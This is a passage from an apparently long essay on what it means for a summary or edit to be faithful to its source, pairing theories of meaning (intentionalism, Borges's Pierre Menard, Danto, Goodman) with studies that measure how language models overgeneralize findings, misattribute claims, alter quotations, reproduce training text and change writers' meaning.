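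Agreement with people is an ambiguous goal. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that two groups of people had rated. One judge's scores correlated with three experts' scores at between 0.43 and 0.61, but with five crowdworkers' scores at no more than 0.07. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. They apparently had a different idea of a good summary, which would make them another interpretive community in Fish's sense.

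### Attribution to identified sources

The third method relies on human raters. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a sentence as "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would agree with "According to the source", followed by the sentence.

Raters work in two stages. They first read the summary without the source and say whether they can understand all of it. In the sound summary of the drug trial, "The result" clearly refers to the previous sentence, so a rater can spell out the second sentence as "The finding that adults with mild insomnia fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on the drug may not apply to severe cases." If the summary had ended "It may not apply to them", the rater might not know what "it" or "them" meant, and the summary would not reach the second stage. Rashkin and colleagues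 hide the source at first because raters who can see it tend to fill in the summary's gaps themselves.

The raters then see the source and apply the test to the whole summary at once. "According to the source, people with insomnia fall asleep 9 minutes sooner on the drug" is false, so the broad summary fails. The summary with the denial fails because of its second sentence, although it received half marks under entailment checking. The sound summary passes. Five people rate each summary, and the majority decides.

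The copied first sentence, "According to the source, in a trial of 120 adults with mild insomnia, those given the drug fell asleep 9 minutes sooner," is true. But the guidelines require raters to reject a summary that misrepresents the source by leaving out important context, so each rater has to decide whether the warning about severe cases is important, which depends on who the readers are and what they need the summary for. Entailment checking doesn't involve this judgment, and whoever writes a checklist makes it in advance.

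For each item on the list of what a report can lose, the table shows whether entailment checking and the "according to" test catch it. The table leaves out model judges because what they catch depends on their instructions.

| What the summary loses | Entailment checking | "According to" test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Misses it if the meaning is close | Misses it if the meaning is close |
| Literal content | Catches changes, misses omissions | Catches changes, and omissions that mislead |
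| Implied content | Misses the loss, and may reject a correct report of what the author implied | Mostly the same, because raters must not assume more than the text conveys |
| Strength | Catches it if the classifier is good | Catches it |
| Scope | Catches it if the classifier is good | Catches it |
| Attribution to others | Catches it if the classifier is good | Catches it if raters are strict about who said what |
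| Emphasis | Misses it | Catches it only if the result misleads |
| Stance | Misses it | Depends on whether the rater sees the irony |

For wording, a simple text search does better than any of these methods, at least where the summary uses quotation marks.

Omissions can distort a source while leaving every remaining sentence defensible. In one of the stories that Park and colleagues studied, a news report that a man had allegedly raped his former partner became an account of a conversation that "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The account doesn't contradict the report, but it no longer presents the assault as something the man allegedly did. At least one model judge found a distortion of this kind, about who did what to whom and why, in 34 percent of the 562 stories that had passed a claim-by-claim check for contradictions. Two judges agreed on only 27 stories, so the true figure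 may be much lower.

### The summary each position would accept

Davidson's account makes the supplier memo look a little like the hippopotamus. If a summarizer reads "sanction" as "approve" and writes "The memo says that the board should sanction the new supplier", she has repeated the manager's words, but the two of them aren't samesayers if the manager's word meant "penalize". Whether it did is what the theories dispute. Each would accept a different summary, or the same one for different reasons:

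- An extreme intentionalist thinks the correct summary is "The memo recommends penalizing the supplier." A summarizer who has only the memo can't know that, and the best she can do is "The memo appears to recommend approving the supplier."
- A strict moderate intentionalist accepts "The memo recommends approving the supplier", but not "The manager wants the board to approve the supplier."
- A conventionalist accepts "The memo recommends approving the supplier", and would keep it after reading the manager's private email.
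- A follower of Fish accepts that sentence for the board, but wants "penalizing" for a purchasing department that reads "sanction" as a penalty.
- A hypothetical intentionalist also accepts "approving", unless the board's files show that this manager uses "sanction" to mean "penalize".

A moderate intentionalist with the loose standard, for whom the memo was a close case, might prefer not to choose.

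The methods used to measure fidelity favor some views of meaning over others, though no one decided that they should. An entailment classifier given only the memo will probably accept a summary that says "approving" and reject one that says "penalizing", because the memo mentions the good deliveries and lower costs but not the complaint. An extreme intentionalist would consider the rejected summary correct. Raters who use the "according to" test can flag a source as too ambiguous to judge, and Rashkin and colleagues leave flagged items out of the score. If the raters noticed the two senses of "sanction" and flagged the memo, a model's score wouldn't fall for handling such memos badly. A model judge could reach either verdict, depending on whether it was given the email and told to consider what the author meant.

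A summary can also report the ambiguity: "The memo says the board should 'sanction' the new supplier. It reports punctual deliveries and lower costs, so this probably means 'approve', but the word can also mean 'penalize'. The manager could confirm which is meant." Almost everyone could accept this summary, because it quotes the word, gives the evidence for the likelier reading, and claims only that this reading is likely. A conventionalist might object that the summary invents a doubt, since the memo isn't ambiguous in context, and that the manager has no special authority over what the memo means. But the board would still want to know what its manager is advising.

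Warning the reader about an ambiguous word makes a summary longer. The warning is worth including when the two senses would lead her to opposite decisions and she can easily find out which one the author meant. Both conditions hold for the board, which is about to vote and can call the manager. If there is room for only one line, it could be "The memo asks the board to 'sanction' the new supplier; check whether this means approve or penalize."

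## How far models depart from their sources

The meaning of a real document rarely depends on a word with two opposite senses, as the supplier memo's does. Researchers who compare models' outputs with real sources mostly find simpler errors, such as a trial result applied to kinds of patients the trial never enrolled, or an invented quotation. These researchers count such different things that averaging their percentages wouldn't give a meaningful error rate for language models in general.

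### Summaries that broaden a finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for changes of scope in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. The oldest models were in wide use in January 2024, and the newest, including ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were current in March 2025.

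Peters and Chin-Yee judged scope by grammatical form. A conclusion counted as "generalized" if it

- described a whole category without saying how many of its members it covered, as in "parental warmth is protective",
- put a result in the present tense, or
- recommended an action.

Any other conclusion counted as "restricted".

One abstract concluded that the drug dulaglutide, in either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 generated a summary that called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and the original conclusion doesn't mention safety.

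In the best-known result, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. These figures are net increases and cover only the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of those abstracts already had a generalized conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the summaries had one, so its figure for that instruction is 45 percent.

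The table gives the number of generalized summaries, out of 100, for a plain request and for one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means the second request wasn't tried on that model.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
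| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude 3.5 more likely to generalize in its summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. Another possibility is that the request produced longer summaries, which would have had more chances to include a generalized claim, and one was enough for a summary to count as generalized. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, worked better. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, though many chat apps don't let users change the setting.

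The Claude models did best, and Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between these models' summaries and the originals. That result is less reassuring for Claude 3.7, which produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts contained. ChatGPT-4.5 produced only one more than Claude 3.7, but its difference from the originals was significant.

They also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries by the experts who write for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research for doctors. The experts had covered all 100 full-length articles. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds, but the ratio between their rates would be smaller. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries had been generalized, for example, about 55 percent of the models' would have been. The comparison included no Claude model. Its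 human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office has more reason to exaggerate.

Verb tense is an imperfect sign of how broadly a claim applies. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, and DeepSeek's summary said the study concluded that the surgery "is associated" with fewer. The coding counts this as a broader claim, but few readers would be misled about the study.

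Nearly all the broadening by the older models happened in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had generalized conclusions, and so did 88 of GPT-3.5's summaries of them. Leading medical journals prefer to report results in the past tense, so some of the broadening the study measured may be models dropping that style. Tense can't explain all of it, because the most common change was from a claim about a definite group to a claim about a whole category, as with dulaglutide. Still, the counts probably overstate how often a reader would be misled. They also come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does now.

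### Answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, covered a wider range of faults. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated the answers.

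The full set contains more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages, including answers to extra questions on local news, but the main figures come from 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions. Of these 2,709, 45 percent had at least one issue that a journalist considered significant. The table breaks this figure down, and one answer can count in several rows.

| What the journalists rated | Answers with a significant issue |
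|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% |
| Editorializing | 6% of the 2,221 that referred to the broadcaster's content |
| Direct quotations | 12% of the 1,053 that contained any |

Sourcing is mostly about whether a reader can check a claim. An answer failed if it had no links, or if its links led to pages that didn't exist or didn't contain the claim. Gemini was responsible for much of the total, with significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Forty-two percent of Gemini's answers had no link to any particular page. A missing link is a fault because the reader has to take the answer on trust, but it isn't a departure from a source, since the answer may still be correct and match whatever source it came from.

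Other sourcing faults were false attributions. Gemini answered a question about the Los Angeles fires with a list of causes "according to CBC News", but none of the five links that followed went to CBC. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that he hadn't and falsely attributed that claim to the broadcaster.

The accuracy rating combines truth with fidelity to the source. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini still named him as pope, and Copilot's also gave the date of his death. These answers were false, whatever source they came from. Some errors came from repeating a source too closely. One of Copilot's answers stated that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The same mistake with tense was a problem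 for Davidson's account of reported speech.

Of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content, 15 percent had significant inaccuracies, and this share is a better guide to fidelity. Some of these answers reversed the source's meaning. ChatGPT's answer about Orbán included the claim that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the Swiss report it cited described the EU as reluctant to criticize the country.

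The figure for quotations is the easiest to interpret because the journalists could compare the words. A British union leader had complained of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This would be roughly right as a paraphrase, but compensation usually means money, while a council could mitigate a pay cut by phasing it in. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war", when he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's journalist found that the mistake probably came from news outlets that had reported Trudeau denouncing a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks.

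The ratings for context caught omissions, which many automatic measures of fidelity miss. For example, ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both numbers in the answer are right, but without the 29, the share appears to be 11 percent of all events rather than 86 percent of those studied. A reader would conclude that climate change rarely makes extreme weather worse, when the source suggests that it often does.

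The study has several weaknesses. The journalists rated how AI companies' products treated their own employers' work, and EBU has used the results to press for regulation. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. EBU says language and the availability of sources may partly explain this range, but accepts that journalists may also have applied the scale differently. The opening request to use a particular broadcaster may have encouraged some of the false attributions. EBU suggests that Gemini complied only by naming the broadcaster, without linking to it.

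The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its part of the results allows a rough comparison. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent to 37 percent in about six months. Easier questions may explain part of the improvement, because the second round was less likely to include developing stories, which assistants handle badly. But the second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used mostly paid or business versions.

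EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But when EBU called for tighter rules on AI-generated news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. It also cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10 percent of people said they used chatbots for news.

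### Opinions that lose their owners

AI tools draw on the whole web when they answer questions about the news, so it is often unclear what the source was. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, avoided this problem by giving the tools a fixed set of documents, as a reporter researching a story might. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, nearly all news articles and legal documents. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions, from broad to very specific, using 10, 100 or 300 of the documents. One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence.

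Of the 40 answers, 12 contained something the documents didn't support. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. These numbers are small, since NotebookLM had errors in 2 of its 15 answers and 4 more would have raised its rate to 40 percent. The paper is also inconsistent about whether ChatGPT or Gemini gave only 10 answers, so it is a poor basis for comparing those two. Hagar and colleagues call their own findings "directional".

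The description of the errors is more useful than the count. The tools fabricated several quotations but seldom got names or numbers wrong. Most errors were of two kinds. In some, the tools added a confident description of a document, for example that it was "written for a general audience" or that it was meant for lawyers. In others, they left out who held an opinion, so that a senator's view at a hearing became a plain statement that TikTok is dangerous. Hedging didn't always help, because a phrase like "is seen as" marks a claim as an opinion without identifying who holds it.

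Park and colleagues called this second kind of error "claim laundering". EBU's journalists found it too. Copilot's answer to "What does NATO do?" stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The claim came from a Czech politician, in an interview that Copilot used as its source. In another answer, Copilot gave the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as if it were undisputed, although several economists had rejected it.

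A reporter needs to know who said something before she can decide whether to believe it, so losing the attribution is serious for her. It can be less serious when the question makes clear whose views the answer contains. In their broadest question, Hagar and colleagues asked for the dominant arguments for banning TikTok. If a list of those arguments includes the sentence "TikTok endangers national security," most readers will understand that this is the view of the ban's supporters. They still won't know which supporters, and a reporter who copied the sentence into an article would be asserting it herself.

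### Edits to a writer's own text

When a model edits a text, the author is usually available to say what she meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied both writing with a model's help and editing by a model. They concluded that models change the meaning of people's writing even when asked only for light edits, though some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest.

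The researchers first had 100 American adults write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Of those 55, 28 either didn't use it or used it lightly, for instance to look something up or ask for advice. The other 27 had it generate a large part of the essay. Another model then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral.

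According to the paper's abstract, heavy AI use led to "a nearly 70% increase" in neutral essays. This increase is relative, meaning that the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. If 30 percent of the essays written without AI had been neutral, for example, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would have been. The figure doesn't mean that 70 percent of writers became neutral, although the paper's introduction describes the result as "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays".

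It's also uncertain whether the model caused the increase. Writers were given access to the model at random, but they chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

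A neutral essay also doesn't necessarily misstate its writer's opinion. The questionnaire participants filled in beforehand asked about writing and AI, not money, so it doesn't show what they believed about money at the start. Participants also weren't editing existing essays, so heavy users of the model often had no draft of their own for it to distort.

The writers' own ratings are better evidence. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with the result. Light users' ratings were similar to those of the control group, who had no model. Someone can recognize her opinion in prose that doesn't sound like her, so losing her voice isn't the same as losing her meaning. But the ratings do show a loss that comparing claims would not have found.

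In the second part of the study, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with five different instructions, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

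The names of the instructions are a little misleading. The paper's "minimal" instruction was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't limit the model to minimal edits. Two others asked the model to expand or finish the draft, which required new material. Only the grammar instruction called for light edits, and in the main comparison the model also received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model that acted on those comments would have gone beyond grammar without ignoring its instructions.

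### Whether embeddings measure meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues mainly used embeddings to measure how far the revisions moved from the drafts. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content and language get similar lists. The researchers reduced each list to a point on a flat chart and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were mostly longer and pointed the same way, toward a part of the chart that contained no student essays.

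This is good evidence that the models pushed different essays toward a common way of writing, but weaker evidence that they changed what the essays meant. Embeddings also reflect vocabulary and style, which the models changed a great deal. Their general revisions used 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 percent more adjectives, while the students' revisions changed the use of each part of speech by less than about 5 percent. An essay can therefore move far on the chart by becoming more formal, even if it makes the same argument.

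An edit can also reverse a claim without moving the essay far. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America isn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to edit for grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means nearly the opposite. It kept her conclusion, which the new premise no longer supports, but removed "perhaps". Yet Claude Haiku's general revisions moved essays less than any other model's, and grammar edits moved them less than any other kind of edit.

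Grammar edits alone moved the essays little, according to the paper's appendix. Measured with one embedding model, the average shift was 0.010 to 0.013 when the models didn't have the expert's comments, and about three times as large for GPT and Gemini when they did. Much of the movement in the "grammar" condition therefore came from the expert's advice to improve the essay, not from correcting grammar.

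The claim that models change the meaning of a text while correcting its grammar therefore depends on examples like the one from Claude Haiku, which is convincing. Abdulhai and colleagues say that such changes were frequent, but the length of an arrow doesn't show whether a conclusion changed. Somebody would have to compare the drafts with the revisions and count how often the meaning changed. Better still, the writers could say whether each revision kept what they meant.

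The students' own revisions are an odd standard for fidelity. Their second drafts show how much people typically alter their own essays after getting feedback, and those alterations can include changes of mind. An editor isn't free to change a writer's mind for her, so the drafts don't show how much an editor may alter.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared reviews of research papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers that had one review written by a person and one that detection software had classified as written by a model. The models' reviews were less likely to discuss how clearly a paper was written and more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce its results. This difference in emphasis tells us little about whether the models were faithful to the reviewers' views, because there is no record of what the reviewers thought before they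 used a model. The models' reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. The paper's abstract describes this gap of 0.3 as "a full point higher", an example of people overstating their own finding when they summarize it.

### Which errors depend on a theory of meaning

The worst cases are errors on any theory that allows a reader to be wrong. The student meant that the drawbacks of self-driving cars were greater, her words meant the same, and any informed reader would have guessed that she meant it. As with Bill's remark that he has to work, the theories all give her sentence the same meaning, and the edited version conflicts with it. The same is true of the broadcaster's supposed denial about Musk and the weather statistics. A false quotation is an error even if texts mean whatever each reader makes of them.

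Changes of tense are more doubtful cases. Peters and Chin-Yee object to them partly because scientists may have avoided the present tense for lack of evidence. This is a claim about the scientists' intentions, and an intentionalist would want to ask them. Many researchers who run a trial on 500 patients presumably hope that readers will apply the result to other patients. A conventionalist would look at how medical journals use the past tense, and might decide that it limits a claim in those journals to the people studied. A hypothetical intentionalist would point out that an informed reader knows the house style, so she can infer little from the tense about how cautious the authors were. On that view, "is associated" may be a fair report of what they most likely meant.

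The theories also differ on some of the unsupported descriptions that Hagar and colleagues found. Suppose an answer describes a newspaper article as written for a general audience, though the article never mentions its audience. A checker who allows only what the text states or implies will mark this as an error. But a hypothetical intentionalist's informed reader knows what kind of publication a newspaper is, and Skinner would have insisted on finding out whom the writer was addressing. On either view, the description is probably correct and could help a reader understand the article. The same description of a legal brief would be wrong on any theory.

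Even when an edit reverses a sentence, whether it changes the text's meaning can depend on the theory of meaning. Suppose the student glances at Claude Haiku's version, assumes that only the grammar has changed, and sends it to her local newspaper. A conventionalist will say that her essay now claims that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. Most moderate intentionalists will agree, because the new words can't mean what she intended. But an extreme intentionalist holds that a slip of the pen means what the writer intended, and could say the same of this sentence. The student still intends to say that the drawbacks are greater, and she expects readers to understand that. On this view, the edit has changed her words but not what her essay means, though the newspaper's readers would still get her opinion wrong.

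## Exact copies and blended texts

Most summaries report one source in fewer words. A model can also repeat a source exactly, or combine so many sources that nobody can tell where a sentence came from. An exact copy can mislead readers about its source, even though it looks as if it has to be faithful. Some blends of thousands of texts also misrepresent people, although a blend like that seems to have no particular source to be faithful to.

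### Pierre Menard and Cervantes

In 1939 the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges published a short story about Pierre Menard, an imaginary French author who sets out to write *Don Quixote*. Menard wants to produce pages that match Cervantes's novel word for word, by his own efforts and without copying it.

The story's narrator finds Menard's text much subtler than the original. Both contain the phrase "truth, whose mother is history". The narrator reads it as empty praise of history in Cervantes. But because Menard was a contemporary of the philosopher William James, the narrator reads it in his text as the startling idea that historical truth is whatever we judge to have happened. He also finds Menard's style archaic and affected, because Menard is a modern Frenchman writing what was everyday Spanish for Cervantes.

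The philosopher Arthur Danto concluded that a literary work is different from its text. As Aguilar (1999) explains in *Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?*, Danto reasoned that one thing can't have conflicting properties, so if Menard's work is archaic and Cervantes's isn't, they must be two works, though they share a text. Danto thought a work's place in literary history and its relation to its author are part of what it is.

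Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art*, they identified a text by its letters, spaces and punctuation. Cervantes produced that string first, so he is also the author of Menard's pages, and Menard has only found a new way to read them. They accepted that a text can have correct interpretations its author couldn't have understood, such as Freudian readings of *Hamlet*. However, Davies (1991) points out in *Works, Texts, and Contexts* that, on their account, the same letters in two languages can be two texts. "Gift" on Michaels's bottle would be one text in English and another in German.

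This dispute is partly about how many works there are. Both sides can agree that the phrase about history has two readings, but Danto assigns them to two works, while Goodman and Elgin assign both to one. The difference matters more when somebody has to decide what a particular page means. Danto would need to know who wrote the page and when, but for Goodman and Elgin, any reading that is right for one copy is right for the other.

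Suppose a second manager, who likes the new supplier, sends the board her own memo. She hasn't seen the first one, but hers contains the same sentence, "The board should sanction the new supplier." She means "approve". A model summarizing both memos writes, "Both managers say the board should 'sanction' the new supplier." The quotation is exact for both managers, but an extreme intentionalist would say that it hides a disagreement. If we extend Danto's view from literature to memos, there are two recommendations, made by different people for different reasons. Goodman and Elgin could say that the managers wrote one sentence with two interpretations, but that doesn't help a board that wants to know whether its managers agree.

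### Whether Menard is only copying

It's doubtful that anyone could do what Menard does. *Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art* asks why Menard tears up his drafts. If he corrects them by comparing them with Cervantes's text, he is copying, but if he never compares them, he can't know which ones to tear up.

The philosopher Michael Wreen argued that Menard is just a peculiar copyist, because he had read the novel, intended to produce an identical text, and would have counted only an identical text as success. Christopher Janaway replied that copying requires an accurate causal process, and that Menard's words don't come from the original through one. He imagined one person writing down the name of a color while another tries to guess it. If both write "red", they have produced matching words on purpose, but neither has copied the other. Aguilar thinks Janaway is right that Menard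 didn't copy in the usual way, but agrees with Wreen that copying is the only way to make sense of what Menard did.

*Constructive thoughts on Pierre Menard* (Fokt, 2011) raises a further problem for those who side with Danto. Menard knew Cervantes's novel and gave its words a new interpretation. If that is enough to create a new work, then every reader who interprets the novel in a new way seems to create one too, since writing the interpretation down shouldn't make the difference. Nobody could then misread *Don Quixote*, because an apparent misreading would be a correct reading of some other work. Fokt considers requiring that a new work be created independently of the old one, which would block the argument but might also mean that Menard's text isn't a new work.

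### Passages that models reproduce from training

When a model reproduces a long passage from its training text, its words come from the original through a causal process, unlike Menard's. Davies contrasts two poets who happen to write the same short poem with one poet whose keyboard is connected to two printers. On his account, the printers produce a single work. The model is more like another printer than a second poet, so even someone who agrees with Danto about Menard can say that the passage is a copy and keeps the meaning of its source. Lederman and Mahowald hold the same view of the page in the malfunctioning photocopier.

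Such passages can be long. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text), the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no more than 26 words in a row.

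The percentages combine many outputs and count every matching run of at least five words, so they don't mean that a model produced most of a book in one piece. Most of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten. Some of these short matches could be coincidence, though Liu and colleagues found far fewer matches when they compared outputs with unrelated books. The evidence is stronger for the children's novel *Coraline*, because GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of it in passages of more than 50 words. Models from the three companies also tended to reproduce the same books, and largely the same parts of them, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data.

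The models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one requested. One passage from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different requests. Every word may be Rushdie's, but a reader who mistakes it for the scene she requested will misunderstand the novel.

If nothing marks the passage as Rushdie's, she may also be wrong about who wrote it. Borges's narrator recommends false attribution as a way to enliven old books, and suggests reading *The Imitation of Christ*, a medieval work of devotion, as if James Joyce had written it. When someone unknowingly publishes a reproduced passage as her own, her readers also attribute it to the wrong author, but they don't know they are doing so. Suppose the passage contains the sentence "I have never trusted doctors," which a character says in the novel. Although the model has copied the sentence accurately, she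 says something new by using it in her essay, where it looks like her own opinion.

### Quotations out of context

Quotation marks prevent this confusion by showing that the words are somebody else's. They also make the original context relevant, so a person who quotes misleadingly can't cite Menard and claim to have given the words a new meaning.

Suppose an engineer writes in a letter, "My colleagues think the bridge is safe. They have not looked underneath it." A summary then reports that the letter describes the bridge as "safe". The word is in the letter, but the engineer was reporting an opinion in order to cast doubt on it. An intentionalist will reject the summary because the engineer didn't mean that the bridge is safe, and a conventionalist will reject it because the two sentences together don't mean that. Goodman and Elgin don't have to defend it either, since one word isn't the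 same text as the whole letter.

Sometimes the missing context is only a date. If somebody in December quotes the March memo's "costs are falling," adding "in March" would be enough.

### Stories made from news reports

A story that a model writes from a news report is partly a blend. The events come from the report, but the scenes and much of the wording come from what the model learned in training. In the study by Park and colleagues, three small models summarized about 2,000 news articles and also retold them as stories through assigned narrators. The instructions for the stories included "do not invent facts".

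The table shows how often the model judges found each kind of change, leaving out changes that they thought the narrator's viewpoint justified.

| Change from the article | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| A claim loses its attribution | 45% | 34% |
| Important content is missing | 44% | 33% |
| New facts or evaluations appear | 42% | 55% |
| A stated cause loses its link to its effect | 2.4% | 16.9% |
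| A harmful act loses the person who did it | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Perpetrator and victim change places | 0% | 1.2% |

Some judges were much stricter than others, so the contrast between the columns is more reliable than any single figure. For the last three kinds of change combined, two judges agreed that there was a problem in 6.4 percent of stories and 0.4 percent of summaries. The stories were also shorter, averaging 194 words compared with 304 for the summaries, which may explain some of what they lost.

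When the judges could tell whether one of these last three changes made the perpetrator seem more or less responsible, it reduced the responsibility 67 percent of the time. The "neutral observer" was the most lenient narrator, even more than the perpetrator, with 35 changes that reduced the perpetrator's responsibility and 2 that increased it. Only bereaved relatives clearly tended to increase it.

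The stories used the passive voice about half as often as the articles did, so looking for it wouldn't have helped here, though editors often do so when they suspect that a text is hiding who did something. "The conversation escalated" is in the active voice but leaves out the man who committed the assault.

### Three memos and one recommendation

Combining several sources can produce a misleading text even if no claim in it is wrong. Suppose three managers each write a clear memo about a supplier. They agree that the board should approve the supplier only if it is both reliable (*p*) and cheap (*q*), but they disagree about the facts.

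| | Reliable (*p*)? | Cheap (*q*)? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three managers think the supplier is reliable (*p*) and two think it is cheap (*q*), but only one thinks it is both. If a model combined these views into "The managers consider the supplier reliable and cheap", the board would probably conclude that its managers favor approval, when most of them oppose it.

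In real documents, an author who accepts only *p* has often simply not mentioned *q*. If the second memo never discussed price, the combined sentence would credit the memo's author with an opinion on price.

If a fraction *a* of the authors accept *p* and a fraction *b* accept *q*, then at least a fraction *a* + *b* − 1 accept both. So if two-thirds accept each claim, as few as one-third may accept both. The combined sentence is safe, in that most authors are certain to accept both claims, only if *a* + *b* is more than 1.5. This is the case when more than 75 percent accept each claim.

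Every additional claim makes the problem worse. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay raise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. But no worker believes all three, so they all vote against the sacrifice. A summary that gave the majority view on each question would support a sacrifice that all three workers reject.

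List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group wants a complete set of judgments that is consistent and includes whatever follows from it. No procedure can guarantee this if it also has to

- work for every combination of rational individual judgments,
- give no one's judgments special weight, and
- treat every question in the same way, settling each one only by what individuals think about that question.

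Groups avoid this by giving something up. A court can vote on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, and let the verdict follow from those votes, even if most of the judges disagree with the verdict. A committee can let its chair decide, or take no position on questions where it lacks a large majority.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out a similar problem with numbers. Suppose three analysts estimate a company's revenue, costs and profit as 10, 9 and 1; 8, 3 and 5; and 12, 10 and 2. In each set, profit equals revenue minus costs. But the median estimates are 10, 9 and 2, although revenue of 10 and costs of 9 would give a profit of 1.

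A summarizer can avoid the problem more easily than a court because she doesn't have to produce a group opinion. She can write, "Two managers consider the supplier reliable and two consider it cheap, but only one thinks it is both, and the other two oppose approval." The theorem limits how a group can form a single view, so it doesn't apply to a description of several views.

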